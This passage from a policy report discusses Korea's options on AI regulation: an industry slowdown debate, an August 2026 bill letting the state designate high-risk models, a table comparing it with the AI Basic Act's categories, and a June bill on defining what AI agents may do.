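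Whether a slowdown is feasible depends largely on who joins. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and sympathizing with an essay's aims does not commit a company to delaying a product. Meta and Nvidia's opposition therefore matters, although both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips used to train models, while a slowdown could protect the companies that are already ahead.

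The effect of a slowdown on Korea would depend on which developers it covered. If only the leading developers slowed down, Korean companies would have time to catch up, but the same limit on all developers could preserve the present gap.

### The August 2026 bill on high-risk models

Korea cannot control how fast American companies develop AI, but it can decide which powerful models need closer supervision at home. On 3 August 2026, Kim Sung-won (김성원) of the People Power Party and nine other members introduced a bill that would let the state designate and manage "high-risk AI models", defined as those that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. It is also meant to create a system for responding to cyber threats from AI.

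According to An, the sponsors argue that the Act has only general provisions on high-impact AI and lacks proper safety management for high-risk models. This understates Article 32, which already covers the risks of very large models. The bill would add a decision by the state based on the danger a model poses.

| Category | What brings a model or system into it | Who decides | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
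| High-impact AI (Articles 33 and 34) | Use in a listed field, with a potentially significant effect on life, safety or basic rights | The company, which can ask MSIT to confirm | Risk plan, human oversight, user protection and records |
| Very large models (Article 32) | At least 10²⁶ operations in training, plus other criteria | The operator applies the legal criteria | Risk management and reports to MSIT |
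| High-risk models (August bill) | Possible serious danger to national security or public safety | The state | Management by the state, with the details still unclear |

Suppose a developer sells a coding assistant that is also extremely good at finding weaknesses in other people's software. Writing code is not a listed field, so the assistant is probably not high-impact AI. If efficient methods kept its training below 10²⁶ operations, Article 32 would not apply either. The developer would have to tell users they are dealing with AI and label the output, but it would have no special safety duties. Under the August bill, the state could designate the model because of what it can do.

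This is a real gap, and the bill's approach has an advantage over a fixed threshold, which becomes a worse guide to danger as training methods improve. But it also requires more from officials, who would need the expertise to test a model and preferably access to it before release. Otherwise, they would be designating models after the damage had begun. It is unclear what criteria they would use and whether they could block a release. For a foreign model, the state could at most restrict its use in Korea, so the bill would do little to slow frontier development.

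A separate bill deals more directly with agents. Kim Hyun (김현) of the Democratic Party and 11 other members proposed on 25 June that businesses should define in advance what an AI agent is allowed to do and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. The rule would apply to ordinary agents as well as those built on the most powerful models.

Kim Dong-won (김동원) reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (2026) that on 6 November the presidential committee on AI strategy decided the government should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. The committee made an exception for defence and security, which the Act does not cover, and wants separate legislation for them. The August bill would amend the Act to protect national security, so it falls partly under each approach, and the Assembly may have to divide it.
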